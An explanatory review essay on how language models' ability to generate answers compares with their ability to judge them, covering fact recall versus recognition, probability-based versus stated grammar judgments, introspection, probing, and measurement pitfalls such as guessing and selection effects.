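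For most models, Δ was negative on antipresuppositions. GPT-4o chose the right word on 64 per cent of the items it judged correctly and on all of those it misjudged. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising an inappropriate word may interfere with choosing the right one. A simpler explanation is that models make mistakes on different items in the two roles. If a model chooses badly where "the" is right and judges badly where "a" is right, it will choose well on the items it misjudges.

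GPT-4o's high Δ on one false-presupposition dataset, 94 points, reflects its tendency to label responses "not accepted" more than knowledge shared between speaking and judging. Each model seems to have judged its own responses. If so, a listener that labelled every response "not accepted" would be right exactly when the speaker was, giving a Δ of 100. GPT-4o came close to doing this. Its scores imply that it correctly labelled nearly all the responses that had rejected the false assumption, but only about a tenth of the others.

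### Recalling and recognising facts

Davidson and colleagues separate gaps in factual knowledge from gaps in computation and taste partly because facts are easier to study. An answer about a fact is clearly right or wrong, and researchers can trace it to particular training sentences. Computation also has clear answers, but a model's skill at it seems to draw on many scattered examples. Questions of taste lack clear answers, and researchers can't trace a model's judgments about them to particular training sentences.

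To control what models had seen, they invented 150 facts, for instance that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences alone and tested them repeatedly along the way. A recall question asks what cures the disease, and a recognition question asks whether Hoibalbali does. The recognition score is

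V = (1 − α) · P(accepts a right answer) + α · P(rejects a wrong answer)

Here α is the share of candidates that are wrong, which they set to one half.

Recognition of the invented facts improved before recall in all eight models, and in most of them recall caught up with more training. When the researchers continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models. In another experiment, they rewrote the sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the old and the new one when asked to verify them.

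The models may have been judging by little more than familiarity. The wrong candidates apparently paired an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali with malaria, so a model could reject them and accept any pairing of invented names without knowing which cure belonged to which disease. Familiarity would also explain why models accepted both answers after an update, since they had seen both. Pairing Hoibalbali with another of the invented diseases would test this, but Davidson and colleagues avoided such questions because they considered the right answer undefined.

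### Coverage and frontier models

Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can control their training data, so Davidson and colleagues used topics that the web covers to different degrees. They asked about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, from 2002 to 2024. The wrong candidate answers were close to the correct ones, such as a price up to 2 per cent off or a lottery draw with two of its five main numbers changed. For the least covered facts, models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could also recall it.

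The next table shows percentages averaged over the three topics, at low reasoning effort. The last column shows the score after the usual correction for guessing, which doubles the score and subtracts 100.

| Model | Recall | Recognition | Recognition, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 73 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 | 63 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 64 |
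| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 34 |

Recognition leads by 18 to 33 points in the raw scores, but the correction removes almost all of that lead. Davidson and colleagues calculate the gaps for these models from the raw scores. Their own correction, which would subtract 50 points from the recognition score here, wouldn't put the two abilities on the same scale either, because a perfect judge would score 50 and a perfect generator 100.

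Recognition is well ahead of recall on facts with moderate coverage, although the averages don't show it. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled 50 per cent of scores, accepted 80 per cent of the right ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a corrected recognition score of 68. If two people disagreed about such a score and asked the model about each claim, it would accept only the right one about 70 per cent of the time and only the wrong one about 2 per cent of the time. The lottery lowers the averages because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong draw in 40 per cent of cases.

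Some models declined to answer hard recall questions, which counted as failures, but none declined to verify an answer, so refusals lowered only the recall scores. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT model tested, scored zero on recall partly because of refusals.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed recall, but it made GPT-5.4 Mini accept more right answers (91 per cent, up from 71) and reject fewer wrong ones (43 per cent, down from 54).

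### Other comparisons on recent models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact had open and multiple-choice questions, some following the order of the source text and some reversing it. A model might know where the band Oasis played its first gig but not be able to say which band first played at that club. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because they help equally in both directions, but if multiple-choice scores were very high, there would be little room for a difference.

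Their main result is that frontier models store 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but fail to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. Part of that gap arises because the criterion was stricter for recall than for storage. A fact counted as stored if the model could produce it in either of two tasks that included the original passage, but as recalled only if the model answered all four open questions correctly. A model that answered each question correctly 93 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would answer all four correctly for only 75 per cent of facts.

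Calderon and colleagues found that when models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. Davidson and colleagues report flat recall scores, but they compared low effort with medium, not no reasoning with reasoning. Most of the benefit may come from the first few steps, which could explain the difference.

A model can also appear to forget facts when only the style of its answers has changed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. On a set of trivia facts, its open answers then matched the reference 44 per cent of the time, down from 63, while its multiple-choice score hardly changed. In 300 cases where the model's answer had matched before training but no longer did, 77 per cent of the new answers were too long or in the wrong format. Showing the model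 four worked examples recovered the right answer in 90 per cent of the 300 cases.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a simple notation. A program can check these proofs, so when a model contradicts itself, the program can establish which answer is wrong. Models often wrote invalid steps that they correctly rejected when they saw the same steps in isolation. This doesn't make the models better judges overall, since they may also reject valid steps.

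Proof checking may also vary less between models than solving does. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller open models come within about 10 per cent of frontier models at checking proofs, although frontier models are much better at solving problems. Correcting for guessing would increase a difference of ten points to 20 points.

### Why the order differs between tasks

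How much a judge needs to know depends on where the wrong candidates come from. Someone who remembers only that a team won easily can reject a score in which it lost. Partial knowledge is less useful when the candidates are a model's own likely mistakes, because the same partial knowledge helped to produce them. Models faced such candidates when they judged counterfeit programs and when they chose among their own trivia answers. In the trivia task, models did much better at judging than at producing once Jiang and colleagues made the wrong answers easier to reject.

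Davidson and colleagues instead made the candidates harder to judge, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. The odds that GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash would reject a wrong song were about 40 per cent lower when it had held that rank a few weeks earlier or later than when it was a random song from the top ten.

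How common the right answer is also matters. A model may have seen an old basketball score often enough to recognise it but not to recall it. With a very common program, writing the usual version is easy, and noticing a departure from it is harder. The German sentences show a similar contrast within one task. Models judge little or no better than they produce when the right word is "a", which they favour and readily choose, but much better when they need to override that habit and choose "the".

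A generator that can decide what to say can avoid what it doesn't know. Whoever writes a story chooses its events, while someone else chooses the questions about it. A question about a closing price gives the generator no such choice. The raw error rates reported by Mancoridis and colleagues fit this explanation. Producing examples was easier than classifying them only for psychological biases, where a textbook case would be enough.

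These three conditions tend to occur together, and no study seems to have varied them separately. A study could isolate the freedom to choose by asking a model for the score of any 2013 basketball game it can recall, then having it judge scores from games that someone else picked. I expect the model would do better at recall in this test, even though models do better at recognition when the researchers choose the games for both tasks.

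## Stated judgments and internal probabilities

When a model's stated judgment is wrong, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but fail to report it. With openly available models, researchers can look for unreported knowledge by reading the probabilities the model assigns to a text, without asking for a judgment. Most of this work concerns grammar.

### One pair of sentences, two tests

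*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Linguists call these minimal pairs. The probability of a sentence is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. The numbers below are invented.

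| Word | "Every child has studied" | "Every child have studied" |
|---|---|---|
| Every | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| child | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| has / have | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| studied | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Whole sentence | 0.000000002 | 0.00000000004 |

Both sentences are very improbable, as nearly all sentences are, but the first is 50 times as probable as the second. The whole difference comes from the verb, because the other words contribute equally. Researchers usually report the difference between the logarithms:

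Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Here it is about 3.9, and any positive value means that the model prefers the first sentence.

Researchers can instead ask the model for a judgment. They can number the two sentences, ask which is better English, and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They can also show the model one sentence and ask whether it is a good sentence of English. To answer, a model must not only tend to write "has" after "every child" but also interpret what the question means by a good sentence, apply that standard to the given text, and connect the result to the right label.

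The probability of a sentence is the chance that the model would write it. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences therefore tests generation, while asking the model to judge them tests evaluation. When the question includes both sentences, the two tests use the same items and guessing scores 50 per cent on both, which makes this a more even comparison of the two abilities than most.

Hu and Levy tested six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with three wordings of each question. Besides grammar, the tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence and judging which word fits better, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the". Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave a higher score than any wording of the question. The further a question was from next-word prediction, the less closely the models'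 answers matched their probabilities.

The comparison favours the probabilities when the model judges sentences one at a time. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the sentence with "has" and 0.7 for the one with "have". It ranks them correctly but accepts both, so it scores 50 per cent. When Hu and Levy showed both sentences together, the judgments became more accurate for every model that had been above chance, but the probabilities were still generally more accurate. Judging sentences separately therefore explains part of the gap, but these models also seem to have been better at generating grammatical sentences than at evaluating them.

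### The dispute over eighty sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half the sentences were ungrammatical, and each model judged every sentence ten times. The models were right 57.2 per cent of the time and answered "yes" 74.7 per cent of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were more accurate and more consistent. Dentella and colleagues argue that someone who has learned a rule both follows it and recognises violations of it, so these results cast doubt on whether the models have a human-like command of language.

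The bias towards "yes" hides some sensitivity to grammar. Based on the published rates, text-davinci-003 accepted about 95 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 84 per cent of the ungrammatical ones, text-davinci-002 accepted 69 and 51 per cent, and ChatGPT accepted 82 and 68 per cent. According to *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, people have the same bias to some degree. The paper also found frequent response biases in 16 open models.

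A model's answers can vary even when its probabilities don't, because it draws tokens at random from those probabilities. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent will say "no" about twice in ten tries. Dentella and colleagues overlooked this when they expected models to be at least as stable as people, on the grounds that a program doesn't get tired or distracted.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the relevant feature, and compared their probabilities. The two davinci models always or nearly always gave the grammatical version the higher probability, except with centre embedding, where clauses sit inside other clauses ("The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught got away"). People scored only 47.1 per cent on these sentences.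 The size of the difference in probability also predicted how many people would accept a sentence, with correlations of magnitude 0.74 and 0.67, so it accounted for roughly half of the variation.

Hu and colleagues also question the answer key. The key marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences of that type. When they repeated the questions with the exact instructions given to people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people by the original key. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise concludes that the negative results need strong qualification.

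The best argument for the original study is that researchers test people by asking them. A person can reject "Apple ate I an" without seeing a correct version next to it. Researchers apply a different standard to models if they give them a matched pair of sentences and read the probabilities. They can't test people that way, because nobody can read the probability that a person assigns to a sentence. The probability of a single sentence is also a poor substitute for a judgment. When defenders of the study looked for the cut-off that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, it classified only about 60 per cent of them correctly.

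People can speak grammatically without being able to explain a rule or knowing the word "grammatical". A question about grammar tests that extra knowledge too, so a model's wrong answer doesn't show that it lacks the rule. A single probability cut-off can also be expected to fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because a sentence's probability depends mostly on its length and on how common its words are. Researchers use matched pairs of sentences to remove those influences.

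The two results are compatible, since the davinci models nearly always assigned the higher probability to the grammatical form but couldn't reliably say whether a sentence was grammatical. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers as its performance, the distinction linguists draw between what speakers know and what they do on a given occasion. They also report the linguist Roni Katzir's objection that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because a model, unlike a person, gains nothing from more time. Whichever view is right, a user who asks one of these models to check grammar gets its unreliable answer. The comparison is often impossible for newer commercial models because OpenAI did not release the necessary probabilities for its chat models.

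A follow-up study avoids the objection about grammatical terms. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked seven models and 400 people simple questions about short texts. In one text, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. As a group, the models performed at chance, while people were mostly right and rarely changed their answers. The best model, ChatGPT-4, was right 83 per cent of the time. This is better evidence that these models understood less than people did, because answering requires only reading. The paper adds that the best people beat the best model, since 51 people made no mistakes, but a comparison with ChatGPT-4 should also include the 349 people who made some.

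### Whether a model can report its own preferences

A model that judges grammar by consulting its own probabilities should give answers that match them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 sentence pairs and eight wordings of the question. When a question offered both sentences, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results:

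Δ_asked = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

The first sentence is option 1 in prompt p₁ and option 2 in p₂. If a model favours the answer "1" regardless of the sentences, the effects in the two brackets cancel.

Asking a model for its judgment and comparing its probabilities were both accurate methods, but they agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25. If each method were right on 90 of 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that only about three of each method's ten mistakes were on the same pairs. This small overlap suggests that the model's answers and its probabilities depend on partly different knowledge.

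On the same pairs of sentences, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored higher by their probabilities than when asked, while larger models scored higher when asked. On grammar, then, generation was ahead of evaluation only in the smaller models. GPT-4's good answers in the dispute over the 80 sentences fit this pattern.

A model could answer correctly without introspection, by applying what it has read about grammar. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted a close relative's. The closest relatives were versions of the same OLMo-2 model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. A model's answers predicted these relatives' probabilities about as well as its own. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The analysis used 294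 pairs, after excluding those on which nearly all models and methods agreed.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random words, and on those texts a model's answers could not agree with its probabilities just because both were correct. They again found no sign of privileged access.

The strictest part of this test covers only OLMo-2, because no other model tested had such near-identical versions. These had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were base models, which are the least suited to answering questions. A separate analysis of the larger models also found nothing, but it had to rely on less closely related models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

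*Looking Inward* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It found that models trained to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of a reply they would give, predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. *Looking Inward* also reports that the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as a film review, and that the training didn't help with related tests of self-knowledge. Even if models can learn to predict simple features of their replies, this doesn't show that their judgments about grammar reflect the probabilities they use when writing.

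### Helium and oganesson

Probability is a poor guide to correctness when the sentences compared are not a matched pair. The ungrammatical "Every child have studied" could easily be more probable than "Every archaeologist has hibernated", which is strange but grammatical. Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, illustrate the same problem for answers to questions with a request for an example of a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a good judge should accept both with near certainty, but any normal speaker will say "helium" far more often. A model that rarely writes "oganesson" but accepts it when asked is therefore not failing at either generating or judging answers.

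Their theorem gives the relationship that one should expect instead. It describes an idealised speaker who may be unsure which answers are right, but who never offers an answer as right while believing it wrong, or as wrong while believing it right. For a question *x* and an answer *y*,

p_V(y|x) / (1 − p_V(y|x)) = [p_G(y|x) / p_G′(y|x)] · r(y,x)

- p_V is the probability that the speaker, as a judge, gives to *y* being right. The left side is therefore the odds that *y* is right.
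- p_G is the probability of saying *y* when asked for a right answer.
- p_G′ is the probability of saying *y* when asked for a wrong answer.
- r is the average chance of choosing *y* as a wrong answer when the speaker believes it wrong, divided by the average chance of choosing it as a right answer when the speaker believes it right.

The proof takes three steps and requires only that p_V is neither 0 nor 1:

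1. The speaker offers *y* as a right answer only when believing it right, so p_G equals p_V times the average chance of choosing *y* in that case.
2. Likewise, p_G′ equals (1 − p_V) times the average chance of choosing *y* as a wrong answer when believing it wrong.
3. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem.

An invented example shows how the ratio removes the effect of frequency.

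| | Helium | Oganesson |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is right, p_V | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of choosing it as a right answer, if believed right | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Chance of choosing it as a wrong answer, if believed wrong | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| p_G | 0.396 | 0.00099 |
| p_G′ | 0.0002 | 0.0000005 |
| p_G / p_G′ | 1,980 | 1,980 |

This speaker says "helium" 400 times as often as "oganesson", but the ratio is the same for both. Multiplying that ratio by r, which is 0.05 for both, gives odds of 99 to 1, the correct odds for a belief of 0.99.

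With a real model, researchers can estimate the three probabilities from three prompts, but they can't observe r. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that it is close to 1. Researchers could still rank the answers to one question if r were roughly equal for all of them. But r would differ between answers if, say, a model asked for a wrong answer preferred near misses such as hydrogen to equally common words that are obviously wrong. The paper acknowledges that language models also may not have the consistent beliefs of the imagined speaker.

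### What the correction changes in practice

Rodriguez and colleagues tried two corrected scores. One subtracts log p_G′ from log p_G, a correction motivated by the theorem. The other takes less computation and subtracts the log probability of the answer without the question. They tested how often a right answer scored above a wrong one, with chance at 50 per cent, on three tasks: following writing instructions, writing code, and naming members of a category.

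Even without training, the better correction for each task raised this figure from 57.5 to 81.0 per cent on instructions, from 65.7 to 72.9 on code and from 66.9 to 81.2 on categories. Part of the apparent disagreement between generator and judge was therefore an effect of frequency. Both corrections also brought the generator's scores closer to the judge's, except on code, where the one needing less computation lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. The paper's text says that both corrections helped on every task, which its table contradicts.

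They then trained models with a method called FLORA. When the model's own judgment clearly favours one of two answers to the same question, FLORA trains the generator to give that answer a higher corrected score. It also trains on answers labelled right or wrong. The next table shows the percentage of right answers ranked above wrong ones before and after training, using corrected scores throughout.

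| Task | Model | Before training | Best other training method | FLORA, cheaper correction | FLORA, wrong-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 74.9 | 85.1 | 60.8 |
| Instructions | Qwen3.5 9B | 69.3 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
| Code | Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 83.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories | Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
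| Categories | Qwen3.5 9B | 73.5 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 88.2 |

The better version of FLORA beat the other methods in four settings, tied in one and lost in one. In the setting it lost, ordinary training on the labelled answers did best, so labels alone can account for large gains. The version closest to the theorem left both models worse than they were before training on instructions. The correction still seems to help, because leaving it out of training lowered scores by 1.6 to 6.6 points. The models' accuracy as judges did not fall.

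These tests rank fixed lists of answers, many of which the model would rarely write, and the instructions task had only 20 test prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an improvement in the answer a model would give first. They also chose tasks on which the models already judged better than they generated, so the results can't show how common this pattern is.

### Reading a verdict from inside the network

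A model may also contain information that affects neither its answers nor its verdicts. Rodriguez and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-out* (2025) for the claim that much of a model's knowledge never appears in its answers. Researchers can look for such knowledge about quality in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer of the network.

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple separate classifiers, to predict the scores given by a large model, DeepSeek-V3, from the hidden states of four much smaller models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. A Llama model answered mathematics and science questions, and DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic and factual accuracy. Each small model then read the same grading prompts and answers, and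 the researchers condensed its hidden states for the probe, for instance by averaging them over all tokens.

The probes scored 80 to 90 per cent at separating answers rated 4 or 5 from the rest, and 50 to 60 per cent at predicting the exact score, where guessing would get about 20. On most tasks they did over 20 points better than the same small model did when asked for a score. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluation needs less capacity than generation and that the small models already contain most of what evaluation requires.

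However, the probes learned to predict DeepSeek's scores, so their success shows that they agree with DeepSeek, not that the verdicts were right. If DeepSeek overrates long answers, a good probe will learn to do the same. Li and colleagues also used a probe to choose training examples for a Llama 2 model. Its choices worked about as well as DeepSeek's, and both beat random selection. The probe is therefore useful as a filter that takes little compute, even if it copies some of DeepSeek's errors.

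The comparison between probing the small models and asking them for a grade is also uneven. The models graded without any examples, whereas the probes were trained on labelled ones, though typically fewer than 100 per score. Those labels taught the probes which patterns in the hidden states go with a high score, a connection the models themselves may never have learned. An accurate probe therefore doesn't show that the model itself can judge quality.

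A large network used as a probe on hidden states could learn to check the arithmetic itself, since the states contain much of the original text. The best probe here, however, was usually logistic regression, which only adds up weighted numbers and can't do much reasoning of its own. The small models must therefore have represented something closely related to quality in a simple form. That could be the correctness of the steps or something correlated with it, such as length or a confident style. Training the same classifier on those surface features alone would help tell the two apart.

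Even if a hidden state encodes correctness, the model may not use that information. Researchers could test this by altering the relevant numbers while the model grades an answer and checking whether its verdict changes. If it doesn't, the probe can detect the information but the model doesn't use it to judge the answer. Comparing the probabilities of a minimal pair is less open to this doubt, because it requires no extra training and the same probabilities determine what the model writes.

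## Measurement errors that can create or hide a gap

A model with the same ability in generation and evaluation can score differently on the two because of how researchers measure each. Lucky guesses can inflate a score, as in the earlier example of a model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions but scores 80. This can make a model appear to evaluate better than it generates, while other features of a test can make it appear to evaluate worse.

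### Guessing and clues in the options

The standard correction for guessing estimates the share of questions that a model knew:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here it gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The same model would score 0.70 on questions with four options and 0.64 on questions with ten, and correcting those scores also gives 0.60.

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If the model can rule out two of the four options on the 40 questions it doesn't know, it gets 20 of them right instead of 10. Its score rises from 70 to 80, and its corrected score from 60 to 73. The extra 13 points reflect real but partial knowledge, which helps much more with choosing an answer than with producing one.

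The options in a multiple-choice question can also reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right on 41 per cent of MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would get 10, and on 87 per cent of HellaSwag, one of the thirteen datasets that West and colleagues used. In one chemistry question, the right option is the only one of ten without a unit. If 41 per cent is the true chance level, a score of 64 becomes 39 after correcting for guessing, instead of 60. But a model that sees the question may not use such clues, and Qwen3-4B got only 23 per cent without that training, so the right chance level is uncertain.

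Unlike lucky guesses, a strict scoring rule lowers a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model judges ten options separately and gets credit for a question only if all ten verdicts are right. If each verdict has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the model gets credit for about 60 per cent of questions.

Models rank differently when they answer freely than when they choose from options. Guessing alone can't explain this, because correcting every model's score for the same chance level leaves their order unchanged. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compares 17 models in both formats, on questions specific enough to answer without options. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the ranking on MMLU-Pro when they answered freely. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science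 questions. Commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise, perhaps because their developers train them for open conversation. The gap between choosing and producing an answer depends on the model, so a result from two models may not hold for others.

Similar average scores can hide differences on individual questions. On mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B got about 52 per cent right in free answers and about 50 per cent when it had to accept the right option and reject all the wrong ones. But it often succeeded on different questions in the two formats. Agreement between the two sets of results was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

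### A bias towards "yes" or towards one position

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) from how readily it says "yes" (bias). In the theory, each answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it is, and the judge says "yes" if the impression exceeds a threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, then

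d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value d′ measures sensitivity, and c measures bias, which is negative for a judge that accepts answers too readily.

The three judges below have the same sensitivity, with d′ equal to 2, and differ only in their thresholds. All figures are percentages.

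| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts if half the answers are right | Correct verdicts if nine tenths are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84 | 16 | 84 | 84 |
| Lenient | 98 | 50 | 74 | 93 |
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 74 | 55 |

A researcher could therefore report anything from 55 to 93 per cent for the same ability to tell right from wrong.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. In the dispute over 80 sentences, text-davinci-002 was correct more often than the newer text-davinci-003 (59 per cent against 55.5), but text-davinci-003 had the higher d′ (about 0.65 against 0.47). With only 40 sentences of each kind, both differences could be due to chance.

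When half the answers are right, the correction for guessing subtracts the false-alarm rate F from the hit rate H. This removes bias if the judge either knows the answer or guesses, whereas d′ removes bias if the judge has graded impressions. To find out which description fits better, researchers can ask the judge how confident it is, or read the probability it assigns to "yes", and see how H and F change together as the threshold moves.

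Showing a judge a right and a wrong answer side by side avoids the bias towards "yes" but can introduce a bias towards one position. Suppose a judge recognises the right answer in 60 of 100 pairs and picks the first answer in the other 40. It scores 100 if the right answer always comes first, 60 if it always comes second, and 80 on average if the order is random. Asking about each pair in both orders, and counting only the pairs the judge gets right both times, gives a score of 60.

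### Choosing items by their results

Testing a model on wrong answers it has already accepted can make it look worse than an equally good judge. Suppose a researcher has 200 wrong answers, half easy to reject and half subtle. A model rejects 95 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the subtle ones, or 75 per cent overall. The researcher keeps the 50 that the model accepted, 5 easy and 45 subtle. If the model judges these 50 again, it will reject about 59 per cent of them. A person who also rejected 75 per cent of the original 200, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, will still reject 75 per cent, 16 points more than the model.

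Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, suggest that hard negatives may explain why models in the study by West and colleagues did worse at choosing answers than at writing them. West and colleagues built hard negatives for only two of their thirteen datasets, so this can't explain the results on the other eleven unless the published options were also selected for difficulty. Hard negatives are still useful for finding out what fools a model, but the score on them doesn't measure the model's usual accuracy.

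Researchers can also create a gap by keeping only the questions a model answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and another 50 questions half of the time. A researcher asks each question once and keeps the 70 or so that the model got right. Its generation score on these is 100 per cent, but if it answered them again, it would get about 76 per cent. A model that judged as reliably as it answered would seem to judge 24 points worse than it answered. Gao and colleagues kept only correct programs, which fixed the generation score at 100 per cent in this way. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one attempt to select the questions and a new attempt to measure the generation score.

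Human scores can go through the same kind of selection. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of experts, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. If two experts each have an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the better of their attempts succeeds 84 per cent of the time. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long tasks take people using only the 495 successful attempts out of 733. Leaving out failed attempts is sensible because they don't show how long a solution takes, but the resulting times describe only the people who succeeded.

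### Unequal effort

Suppose a model scores 60 on both generation and evaluation when it answers directly, and 80 on both when it writes out its reasoning first. Letting it write out its reasoning on only one task would create a 20-point gap in favor of that task. This can happen by accident, because models are more likely to write out their reasoning when asked for a solution than when asked a yes-or-no question.

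Giving the same permission on both sides doesn't guarantee the same effort. All 17 models in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their answer wasn't among the options, they tried again or went through the options one by one. On one question about the entropy of a gas, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88, found no such option and settled for 3.2. (The right answer was 0.)

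People also vary their effort, for instance when someone pays them for correct answers. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that mentioning payment in the prompt had no significant effect on language models, and concludes that they always exert the maximum effort their architecture allows. The first finding is useful for anyone who copies a human study's instructions into a prompt. The conclusion is too strong for reasoning models, since gpt-oss-120B judged proofs much better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

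### The demands of the format

A test can require skills other than the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank call these extra requirements task demands and distinguish them from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand, because the model must also interpret the wording.

The researchers expected such demands to hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more, and tested this on 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the four tasks compared producing an answer with choosing one. One of these used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The right answer is $1.50, and the tempting one is $3. To choose, the model only had to give the right answer a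 higher probability than the tempting one. The other two tasks, predicting a word and recognising the grammatical sentence in a pair, compared the model's probabilities with its answers to a question.

Models generally did better with the less demanding format, but its advantage shrank as models grew. This effect of size was statistically significant for three of the four tasks, though only barely for grammar, and was not significant for the puzzles. When Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, its abilities also showed up earlier with the less demanding formats.

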